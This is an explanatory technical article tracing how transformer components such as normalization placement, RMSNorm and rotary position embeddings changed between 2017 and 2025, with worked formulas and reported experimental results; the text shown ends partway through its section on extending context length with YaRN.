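# How the transformer changed one component at a time, 2018 to 2025

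## The 2017 transformer block and the parts that were later exchanged

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all such models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. It replaced recurrent networks, which process a text one position at a time. A transformer processes all positions of a training text at once, which suits hardware that does many calculations in parallel.

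Since 2017, engineers have replaced almost every component of the transformer, but they have changed the arrangement of those components much less. A component here means any part of the model, or of the way a computer calculates it, that can change while the rest stays the same. Held's Georgia Tech lecture slides, *Training Large Language Models*, describe the changes since 2017 as "minor mods, same skeleton".

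This history raises the questions of how fast new components spread from the papers that introduced them to the most capable models, and whether changing one component at a time makes sudden jumps in AI capability less likely. A sudden jump here means a single advance worth years of progress at the earlier rate. The claim that an architecture which improves by small parts will not produce such a jump needs testing.

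### One token's path through the block

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a learned list of numbers called an embedding. The English–German system of 2017 had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. In the smaller of the two main models that Vaswani and colleagues trained, each embedding has 512 numbers, and the vector that represents a token keeps that length throughout the model.

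The attention calculation described below takes no account of word order, so information about order has to come from somewhere else. In 2017 it came from a second vector of 512 numbers, which the model added to the embedding. For a token at position *pos*, entries 2i and 2i+1 of this vector are

sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512)) and cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512)).

The first entries change quickly from one token to the next, and the last ones take about 60,000 positions to complete a cycle, so each position gets its own pattern.

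The sum then enters the first transformer block, the repeated unit of the model, which has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. The translation system had six blocks that read the source sentence (the encoder) and six that wrote the translation (the decoder). Each decoder block had an extra attention sublayer that used the encoder's output. Most later language models keep only the decoder and drop the extra sublayer, so only the decoder's path matters here.

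In the attention sublayer, the block multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices. This gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The block compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens it may draw on, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of those tokens' values. For all tokens together the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V.

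Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. dₖ is the number of entries in each key, 64 in this model. For each row of scores, softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and sum to one. If a token's scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

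Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so longer keys give larger scores. Very large scores push nearly all the weight onto one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then stalls because small changes to the parameters hardly alter the output. The decoder also needs a mask, which sets the score for every later token to minus infinity. Softmax turns that score into a weight of zero, so a prediction can draw only on the tokens before it.

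The block does all this eight times in parallel, with different matrices each time, and each copy is called a head. Different heads can pick up different relations between words, where a single head would have to average over them. The block joins the eight outputs of 64 numbers into one vector of 512 and multiplies it by another learned matrix.

A residual connection then carries each sublayer's input forward unchanged and adds it to the sublayer's output. The 2017 design follows each addition with layer normalization (LayerNorm), which subtracts the mean of the vector's 512 numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. The result is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the sublayer's input vector.

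The feed-forward sublayer treats each token alone:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

The matrix W₁ widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ brings the vector back to 512. The sublayer also adds two learned bias vectors, b₁ and b₂. The two feed-forward matrices hold about twice as many numbers as the block's attention matrices, but they process each token separately, so information moves between tokens only in attention. A second residual addition and a second layer normalization finish the block. After the last block, the model converts the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

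### What training and generation cost

The learned numbers in all these matrices and vectors are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39.

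Researchers measure the work of training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the usual rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition needed to make the prediction, and the other four work out how each parameter should change. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Vaswani and colleagues estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for their larger translation model, less than a ten-thousandth of that.

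The rule leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million query–key pairs, and one of 2,000 tokens has four million. The mask makes almost half of these pairs irrelevant, but the growth is the same. *How To Scale Your Model* finds that, with typical proportions, the pairwise part of attention takes more computation in training than all the other matrix multiplications only when the text is longer than eight times the model's width, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a model about 8,000 numbers wide. In 2017 the quadratic growth was hardly a drawback, because the sentences in translation were mostly shorter than the model was wide, and at such lengths a self-attention layer needs fewer operations than a recurrent one.

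A model generates text one token at a time, appending each token to the text and running again to get the next. Done naively, each run would recalculate everything for the whole text so far. But the mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, and the system can store them in a key-value cache. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, caching reduces the computation for a text of n tokens from the order of n³ to n² in attention, and from n² to n in the feed-forward sublayers.

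The price is memory. Every block stores a key and a value for every head and every token, so the size of the cache is

2 × bytes per number × head width × key-value heads × blocks × tokens.

The book's example is LLaMA 2-13B, an open model from Meta with 40 blocks and 40 heads of width 128. At two bytes per number, the cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB. The parameters take 26 GB, less than the caches for four such texts. The hardware must read the cache again for each new token, and it does very little arithmetic on what it reads. Memory speed therefore limits attention during generation, and faster arithmetic helps little.

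### How to measure what one component adds

The 2017 paper already included some ablations, which are experiments that remove or revert one component to measure what it contributes. Using one attention head instead of eight, with the amount of computation held constant, lowered the translation score from 25.8 to 24.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Replacing the sines and cosines with learned position vectors barely changed the score, to 25.7, so the position signal could be swapped without harm from the beginning. Vaswani and colleagues kept the sines and cosines because they thought these might work better on texts longer than any in training.

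A difference in BLEU or loss is hard to interpret on its own, and harder to compare across experiments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one. The paper applies this measure to techniques used after training, such as giving a model a web browser, but it works for components too.

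A recipe is the full set of choices for a model: its components, optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule. Suppose a recipe reaches a loss of 3.00 with 10²⁰ FLOP, and with one new component it reaches 2.95 using the same compute. If the old recipe needs 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach 2.95, the component's compute-equivalent gain is 1.5. Both versions should have a good balance of model size and data and a suitable learning rate, because otherwise part of the measured gain comes from tuning one version badly.

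Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, applied the measure to components of the transformer. They took a model with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and recorded the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 200 for the correct token, which is very weak by the standards of deployed systems. A gain measured at that size may not hold at a much larger one, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute.

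The measure also misses some benefits because it counts only training FLOP. A component with a compute-equivalent gain close to 1 can still be worth money to a developer if it makes training more stable, shortens it without removing any arithmetic, or shrinks the key-value cache.

### The old parts and the new

Evidence about the current state of each part comes mostly from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, notes that the details of recent proprietary GPT models are not public. The table's 2017 column follows Vaswani and colleagues, and its 2025 column gives the most common choices in open-weight models.

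| Part | 2017 choice | Typical 2025 choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stack of blocks | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Place of normalization | After each residual addition | Before each sublayer (pre-layer normalization) |
| Kind of normalization | LayerNorm: subtract the mean, then rescale | RMSNorm: rescale only |
| Position signal | Sines and cosines added to the embedding | Rotary position embeddings (RoPE): queries and keys rotated by position |
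| Feed-forward sublayer | Two matrices with ReLU | SwiGLU: three matrices, one of them acting as a gate |
| Keys and values | A separate set for every head | Grouped-query attention: heads share sets; in some models multi-head latent attention: compressed sets |
| Calculation of attention | Full table of scores held in memory | FlashAttention: same result, worked out in chunks |

*The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) describes several exceptions to the typical block. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes after each sublayer but before the residual addition, and its first versions kept separate keys and values for every head. Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both before and after each sublayer. SmolLM3 omits the position signal in every fourth block, where the mask alone gives some indication of order.

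The table also does not explain why a model from 2025 is so much better than one from 2017. *Transformer++*, a blog post that lists much the same substitutions, calls the changes to data, computing clusters and post-training "much more important". It adds that many of the new parts do little for absolute performance and mainly make models cheaper to run.

Attention, feed-forward sublayers, residual connections and training on the next token stayed fixed. The residual connections are probably part of why the other parts were easy to change. A sublayer's output is added to its input, so both must have the same width, and an engineer can rebuild the inside of a sublayer without changing the sublayers around it.

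Even the fixed parts have changed in some models. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, which replaces the single feed-forward sublayer with a set of feed-forward networks and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. It was also trained to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one.

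Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2025, replaced attention itself in three of every four blocks. The substitute, Gated DeltaNet, keeps a small running memory instead of a growing cache. It retrieves specific earlier content less precisely, which is why, according to Raschka, the fourth block still has attention. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, used a variant of attention that needs less compute in its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2. Raschka thinks this was probably because full attention gives better results.

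## Normalization: moved before each sublayer, then simplified

Engineers first moved normalization from after each sublayer to before it, then replaced LayerNorm with a simpler calculation. Each change takes only a few lines of code, but the move made large language models much easier to train. It also made deep layers contribute less to the model's output, a problem researchers are still trying to fix.

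The 2017 block normalizes after each residual addition, which is post-layer normalization, or post-norm. Most later language models use pre-layer normalization, or pre-norm, and normalize the input of each sublayer instead. Let xₗ be the vector that enters sublayer number l, F the sublayer itself and LN the normalization. Then

post-norm: xₗ₊₁ = LN(xₗ + F(xₗ))

pre-norm: xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(LN(xₗ)).

A pre-norm model also normalizes once more after its last block, because nothing else in the design limits the size of the final vector.

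### The gradient through each design

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes. The calculation starts at the output and works back towards the input, multiplying by the derivative of each sublayer on the way. Let J be the derivative of the normalization and F′ that of the sublayer. The factors are

post-norm: J(1 + F′)

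pre-norm: 1 + F′J.

(For vectors, these are matrices and 1 is the identity matrix.) Multiplying out many pre-norm factors always gives one term that is exactly 1. This term belongs to the path that runs only through the residual connections, so part of the signal reaches the first block at full strength, whereas in post-norm every path goes through every J.

Normalization divides by the size of its input, so J is small when that input is large. Chen and Wei (2026) calculated the effect on a deep post-norm model in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*. If a sublayer's output is about as large as its input and unrelated to it, their sum is √2 times as large, and normalization divides the signal by √2. After L sublayers, the residual path carries 2^(−L/2) of the original signal, which is 1/64 for the 12 sublayers of the 2017 encoder and less than one four-billionth for 64 sublayers.

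### Why post-norm needed a warm-up

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, studied the start of training, when the parameters are still random. They simplified the model to one attention head with equal weights on all tokens, and derived bounds on the gradient of the last feed-forward matrix. For vectors of d numbers and a model of L blocks, the bounds are of the order of

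post-norm: d√(ln d)

pre-norm: d√(ln d / L).

The post-norm bound does not depend on depth, but the pre-norm bound halves when the number of blocks quadruples. This is because pre-norm blocks keep adding to a vector that is not rescaled until the final normalization. After L blocks, its expected squared length is between (1 + L/2)d and (1 + 3L/2)d, so the final normalization divides the gradients by a length that grows with √L. In post-norm, the squared length before a block's last normalization is 3d/2 at any depth. Measurements on models with 6 to 14 layers agreed with this, with the gradient staying near 1.6 in post-norm and falling with depth in pre-norm.

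At initialization, a post-norm model therefore has large gradients near the output. A less complete analysis in the same paper suggests that the gradients are smaller towards the input. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, has to be small enough for the largest gradients. The usual solution was a warm-up, which raises the learning rate from nearly zero to its maximum over the first few thousand steps.

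On German–English translation, Xiong and colleagues got 8.45 BLEU from post-norm without a warm-up and about 34 with a 4,000-step warm-up. With a 500-step warm-up, post-norm scored 31.16 at a maximum learning rate of 0.0005 but only 2.77 at 0.001. Pre-norm reached about 34 without a warm-up, and after nine passes through the data it was nearly as good as post-norm after fifteen. For BERT, Google's 2018 model for text understanding, they reported that pre-norm sped up training by about 40%.

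Xiong and colleagues credit pre-norm to Baevski and Auli, who used it in a language model in 2018. The Tensor2Tensor code library offered it the same year. OpenAI's GPT-2 used it in 2019, although Xiong and colleagues list GPT-2 among the post-norm models.

Pre-norm and post-norm reached about the same final quality in those translation models, but their results diverged in larger language models. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared them by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. At 130 million parameters, post-norm reached 26.95 and pre-norm 26.73, so an ablation at that size would have shown almost no benefit from pre-norm. At 250 million, pre-norm reached 21.92, while post-norm failed, with a perplexity of about 1,410.

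Some of that failure may come from tuning. Sun and colleagues used the same learning rate of 0.001 for both designs, and in Chen and Wei's tests a post-norm model with 64 sublayers diverged at rates above 0.0003. But in *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched over learning rates, using a lower range for post-norm, and still found a large gap. Their post-norm model with 3.2 billion parameters ended at a loss of 4.43, while a pre-norm model one eighth that size reached 3.43.

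### Dropping the mean

LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ in one step. For a vector a with n entries and mean μ,

LayerNorm: gᵢ(aᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ, where σ = √((1/n) Σ(aⱼ − μ)²)

RMSNorm: gᵢaᵢ/RMS(a), where RMS(a) = √((1/n) Σaⱼ²).

The scale g and the shift b are learned. For the vector (1, 3, 5, 7), with every g equal to 1 and every b equal to 0, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 4, to get (−3, −1, 1, 3). The squares of these entries average 5, so it divides by √5 ≈ 2.24 to get (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. The squares of the original entries average 21, so it divides by √21 ≈ 4.58 to get (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53).

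Multiplying the original vector by ten changes neither result. Adding ten to every entry instead leaves the LayerNorm result unchanged but changes the RMSNorm result to (0.78, 0.92, 1.06, 1.20).

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed that the division is what makes LayerNorm work and that the subtraction hardly matters. They tested this on the smaller 2017 transformer, translating English into German:

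| Normalization | BLEU, 2014 test set | Seconds per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | training failed | 210 |
| LayerNorm | 26.6 | 248 |
| RMSNorm | 26.8 | 231 |

RMSNorm cut the total time by about 7% and reduced the time that normalization added from 38 seconds to 21. The paper's best-known figure, a time saving of up to 64%, comes from testing a variant that estimates the root mean square from a sixteenth of the vector in a model that matches images with captions, so it does not apply to transformers. Ordinary RMSNorm saved at most 41%, also in that model.

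The mean costs so little to drop because other parts of the model can do the same job. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and so is the matrix multiplication that usually comes before it, so the two can merge. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, subtract from each column of the matrix that column's own mean. The matrix then produces outputs with mean zero for any input, and for such vectors LayerNorm and RMSNorm are identical. (RMSNorm turns (−3, −1, 1, 3) into exactly the LayerNorm result above.)

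In a pre-norm transformer, the vector on the residual path is the sum of an embedding and sublayer outputs, each of which can be centred in advance. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) used this to convert pre-norm models from LayerNorm to RMSNorm without changing what they compute. A model with RMSNorm from the start can presumably learn centred weights where they help.

Guo and colleagues measured 2% to 12% faster inference after such conversions. They also warn that centring may make training better behaved, a benefit that plain RMSNorm could lose. Zhang and Sennrich had found that the internal values of a recurrent translation model averaged −1.60 without normalization, −0.73 with RMSNorm and −0.51 with LayerNorm, so RMSNorm kept the mean fairly small without setting it to zero.

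Developers give different reasons for choosing RMSNorm. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a report on AMD's open model with 3 billion parameters, cites better stability and convergence. The Allen Institute for AI's report *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a more modest reason, that RMSNorm was the safe, standard option. An earlier OLMo had used a LayerNorm without learned parameters, partly to get around software bugs.

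### Deep layers that contribute less

Pre-norm protects the gradient by never rescaling the residual path, but this also weakens the deep layers. Each sublayer gets a normalized input, so its output stays roughly the same size, while the vector it is added to keeps growing. Suppose every sublayer adds an unrelated vector of length 1. After 100 sublayers, the sum has a length of about 10, and the next addition is only a tenth as long. J also shrinks as the vector grows, so the derivative 1 + F′J approaches 1, and the sublayer passes its input on almost unchanged.

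In trained models the growth can be much faster than in this example. Kim and colleagues found that the variance of the vector's entries rises linearly with depth at the start of training and roughly exponentially later in training. The proof by Sun and colleagues allows anything from linear to exponential growth. In their 12-layer model the variance in the last layer reached about 175 after 10,000 steps.

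Sun and colleagues call the result the curse of depth. They removed one layer (a whole block) at a time from Qwen3-8B, Llama 2-13B and DeepSeek-7B, without retraining, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. For many layers after the 18th, removal had little effect on the score. By contrast, in BERT, a post-norm model, the late layers mattered most. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so they also trained two small models that differed only in normalization, and found the same contrast. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found under-used depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

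Removal tests can exaggerate how many layers are wasted, because a model that works without one layer may still need most of its layers together. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) instead trained pre-norm models of 12 to 32 layers and replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation. They counted a layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. All 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, but only 18 of the 32 layers in the deepest were. The deepest model had about 2.6 times as many parameters as the shallowest, but its perplexity was only slightly better, at 13.47 against 13.72.

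Muhtar and colleagues also found slower growth in variance and more effective layers in models that use a mixture of experts or attention heads that share keys and values. Engineers adopted those components to save computation and memory, but the components may also ease this problem as a side effect.

Sun and colleagues propose a fix, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. It lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with 1 billion parameters, and loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in one with 7 billion. But the larger model was trained on only 20 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter, while Instella, with fewer than half as many parameters, was trained on about 4 trillion.

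Later evidence on LayerNorm Scaling is mixed. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for small language models, includes it. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it lowered variance but did not improve the use of depth on any of three measures. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers.

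### Normalizing outputs, queries and keys

Some released models limit the growth by normalizing what a sublayer adds. In the table, LN stands for either LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

| Placement | Result of each sublayer | Released models |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | LN(x + F(x)) | 2017 transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | x + F(LN(x)) | GPT-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 |
| Output only | x + LN(F(x)) | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
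| Input and output (peri-norm) | x + LN(F(LN(x))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

The last three designs keep normalization off the residual path. OLMo 3 kept OLMo 2's arrangement, as *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) notes in its analysis of both models.

Kim and colleagues named peri-norm and explained its advantage. Normalized outputs have nearly constant variance, so the variance of the sum grows about linearly with depth. They trained each design five times at each of three sizes, on 30 billion tokens. At 3.2 billion parameters, peri-norm reached a loss of 3.11 against 3.20 for pre-norm, and an average benchmark score of 58.6 against 56.7. The benchmark averages leave out runs that diverged, most of which were pre-norm, so they probably understate the difference. The benefit may not extend to very deep models, since peri-norm also got worse beyond 96 layers in *LayerRoPE*.

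If queries and keys grow during training, attention scores can become too large even after division by √dₖ. Query-key normalization limits the scores by normalizing each query and key just before their dot product is computed. With RMSNorm and a scale of 1, each normalized query and key has length √dₖ, so their dot product is at most dₖ. Dividing by √dₖ then limits the score to √dₖ, or about 11.3 for heads of width 128. Growth in the query and key matrices cannot raise this limit, although learned scales can.

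Henry and colleagues described a form of the method in 2020. OLMo 2's developers credit a later paper by Dehghani and colleagues, who used it in an image model with 22 billion parameters. OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Instella use it. Gemma 2 does not, according to *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024). *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open mixture-of-experts model, found that the method slightly lowered the training loss and prevented a large spike in the gradients. It also made training almost 10% slower, more than the 7% that RMSNorm had saved in Zhang and Sennrich's transformer, but the developers kept it.

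OLMo 3 normalizes the queries of all heads together as one long vector, and does the same with the keys. With 32 heads of width 128, one head could in principle account for the whole length of both vectors, and its scores could then reach 362. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a milder version in a new model with OLMo 3's settings, where a few heads came to dominate, scores kept growing and the gradients eventually spiked. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth.

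### Bringing back post-norm, or removing normalization

Post-norm still attracts researchers because its deep layers contribute more than pre-norm's. DeepNorm, an early attempt to fix post-norm, multiplies the residual input by a constant α before the addition and starts training from smaller weights. Mix-LN uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones. Both failed in Sun and colleagues' tests on models with 350 million parameters or more. DeepNorm did better in *LayerRoPE*, where it kept improving up to 512 layers, so an unsuitable learning rate may explain part of the earlier failure. Ordinary post-norm diverged at 192 layers and above, even with tuning.

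Chen and Wei, at ByteDance, use a larger constant and a second normalization in a design they call KEEL:

xₗ₊₁ = LN(αxₗ + F(LN(xₗ))), with α equal to the number of sublayers.

The residual input now makes up nearly all of the sum, so the outer normalization hardly shrinks its gradient. About 99% of the gradient remains after 64 sublayers, compared with less than one four-billionth with ordinary post-norm.

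After training on 250 billion tokens, KEEL models had higher average scores than pre-norm models across 14 benchmarks. KEEL scored 39.6 against 37.9 with 64 sublayers, and 60.9 against 57.9 with 1,024. In a comparison at 3 billion parameters, a KEEL model with 512 sublayers scored 55.5, and a wider pre-norm model with 128 scored 52.2. That comparison doesn't account for speed. The deeper model has four times as many sublayers to run in sequence, which can make it slower on the same hardware. None of the released models in the table above uses KEEL.

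Other researchers want to do without normalization. Since the transformer in Zhang and Sennrich's test could not train without it, something else has to control the size of the numbers. Dynamic Tanh (2025) multiplies each entry by a learned constant and applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so it needs no mean or variance. But tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, so 3 and 6 both come out close to 1, and *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) argues that this weakens its control over growth in deep models. Its alternative keeps tanh but bounds the input according to the data. This requires calculating the variance once in each block and estimating it the second time, so the method removes only part of normalization's computation.

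## Rotary position embeddings

Most later language models omit the position vector that the 2017 transformer adds to each embedding. Instead, they rotate every query and key in each attention sublayer by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Jianlin Su developed these rotary position embeddings (RoPE) in 2021, in a series of blog posts and a preprint. RoPE lowered the loss slightly and later let engineers extend, with little extra computation, the length of text that a trained model could handle. Since 2025, several developers have gone back to using less rotation.

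### Why attention needs a position signal

Attention compares queries with keys and averages values without using the tokens' positions. Without a mask or a position signal, the word "bites" gets the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", because it draws on the same three tokens in both. The feed-forward sublayer cannot recover the order, and neither can more blocks.

The causal mask gives the model some information about order. In "dog bites man", the token "bites" can draw only on "dog" and itself, and in the reversed sentence only on "man" and itself. Its vector therefore differs between the two sentences after the first block, and later tokens can pick up the difference from the second block on. But Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that a head without a position signal cannot learn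 to attend only to the previous token. Their proof uses a text that repeats one token, which makes all the keys equal and forces the head to spread its weight evenly.

GPT-3 learned a separate vector for each position and added it to the token's embedding. Such a model has no vector for positions beyond the longest text in training. It also has to learn from data that an adjective at position 5 relates to a noun at position 6 just as it would at positions 805 and 806. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 post by an open research group, adds that developers often pack short texts together and cut long ones, so a token's absolute position may mean very little. Google's T5 model instead added a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens. That method requires the full table of scores, which many efficient forms of attention never build.

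### How rotation encodes distance

Consider a head whose queries and keys have only two entries, so that each is an arrow in a plane. Rotating the arrow (a, b) by an angle α gives

(a cos α − b sin α, a sin α + b cos α).

The direction changes and the length stays the same. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Let φ be the angle from the key to the query before any rotation. RoPE rotates a query at position m by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, where θ is a fixed angle per position. The angle between them becomes φ + (m − n)θ, so the dot product is

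|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ).

The positions now appear only as the difference m − n.

Suppose the query and the key are both (1, 0), the query is at position 10, the key is at position 7, and θ is 0.1 radians. The query rotates by 1.0 radian to (0.5403, 0.8415), and the key by 0.7 to (0.7648, 0.6442). Their dot product is 0.9553, the cosine of 0.3. If both positions shift by 100, to 110 and 107, the angles become 11.0 and 10.7. The rotated vectors are then (0.0044, −1.0000) and (−0.2913, −0.9566), but their dot product is still 0.9553.

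One angle per position would not be enough. At 0.1 radians the pattern repeats about every 63 tokens, so distances of 3 and 66 would look almost the same. RoPE therefore splits a head of width d into d/2 pairs of entries and rotates pair j at its own frequency,

θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d), for j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1,

and the dot product is the sum over all pairs. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs. The fastest turns by 1 radian per token and completes a circle in about 6 tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. The number 10,000 is the base, and a larger base slows down every pair except the fastest.

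RoPE uses the same kind of frequency series as the sines and cosines of the 2017 transformer. That model adds them to the token embeddings once, before the first block, whereas RoPE multiplies the queries and keys by rotation matrices in every block and leaves the values unrotated. RoPE has no learned parameters. EleutherAI found that it added 1% to 3% to running time across a range of model sizes.

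### EleutherAI's comparison

EleutherAI trained otherwise similar models with three position methods, at two sizes. The smaller models had about 125 million parameters and trained on some 30 billion tokens of web text. The larger models had about 1.4 billion parameters and trained on some 8 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed text collection.

| Position method | Loss, 125 million parameters | Loss, 1.4 billion parameters |
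|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute vectors | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| T5's relative method | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

At the larger size, the rotary model also learned about 30% faster than the one with absolute vectors and 10% to 20% faster than the one with T5's method. The hyperparameters came from GPT-3, which used absolute vectors, so the tuning probably did not favour RoPE. However, the larger run was short, at fewer than six tokens per parameter, and an early advantage can shrink as training continues. The evidence supports a modest gain over absolute vectors at both sizes.

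### What the fast and slow pairs do

Su and colleagues argued that RoPE helps because attention fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues showed that it fades only under special conditions, such as when the query and key already point the same way. In the formula above, the cosine can peak at any distance, depending on φ. For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance.

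Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each pair of entries in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. A longer pair can affect the attention score more. The pairs that rotate slowest were much longer than the rest in every layer, and the fast pairs mattered mainly in a few heads, especially in the first and last layers. One of these heads attended to the previous token regardless of its meaning. Fast pairs suit this because their angle changes by up to one radian per token. The slow pairs hardly rotate between nearby tokens, and Barbero and colleagues think the model uses them to match content.

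### Why rotary models fail on longer texts

A rotary model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens breaks down on texts of 4,096. This is surprising because the score depends only on distance, so a query at position 3,000 should still be able to use a key at 2,900. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that the perplexity of LLaMA 7B, a rotary model from Meta, rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096.

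For a given query and key, the score varies with distance as a sum of waves. Training keeps this sum moderate only at the distances that occur in the training data. Chen and colleagues fitted such sums to random points between distances 0 and 2,048. The fitted curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range, but outside it they could exceed 8,000. With a score that large, softmax would put nearly all the weight on a token simply because it is far away.

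The slow pairs are the most likely source of trouble. In a head of width 128, 23 of the 64 pairs complete less than one full turn in 2,048 tokens, and the slowest covers only about 14 degrees. On longer texts, these pairs reach angles that never occurred in training.

Simply training on longer texts works badly. After more than 10,000 steps on texts of 8,192 tokens, the distance over which the model could retrieve information had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

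### Position interpolation and YaRN

Chen and colleagues' position interpolation scales the new positions down to fit the old range. To extend the length from L to L′, the model replaces each position m with mL/L′. With L = 2,048 and L′ = 8,192, position 8,000 becomes 2,000 and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a position apart. Rotation works just as well with fractional positions. This is equivalent to dividing every frequency by s = L′/L, which is 4 here.

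Before any further training, this gave LLaMA 7B a perplexity of 16.1 on texts of 8,192 tokens. Perplexity fell to 7.12 after 200 training steps, below the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens, and to 6.95 after 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the extended models could retrieve a five-digit number hidden in filler text. After 200 steps, the models could do this across their full windows, up to 32,768 tokens, although the test counted a distance as covered if as few as 20% of attempts succeeded.

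A one-line change to a formula and a short training run multiplied the usable context of an existing model by 16. However, the extended model performed worse on short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.2 when the context window was extended to 8,192 tokens, and to 64.7 at 32,768. Other scores fell less.

Squeezing the fast pairs probably explains part of this loss. With s = 16, the fastest pair turns by only 1/16 of a radian per token, so neighbouring tokens become hard to tell apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, treat each pair according to r, the number of turns it makes within the original length. For LLaMA models, their rule is:

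- if r is above 32, keep the frequency θ;
- if r is below 1, use θ/s, as in position interpolation;
- in between, use (1 − γ)θ/s + γθ, with γ = (r − 1)/31.

Llama 2 has an original context length of 4,096 tokens and heads of width 128. Of the 64 pairs in each head, 21 keep their original rotation speed, 18 slow down by the full factor s, and 25 slow down by a smaller factor.

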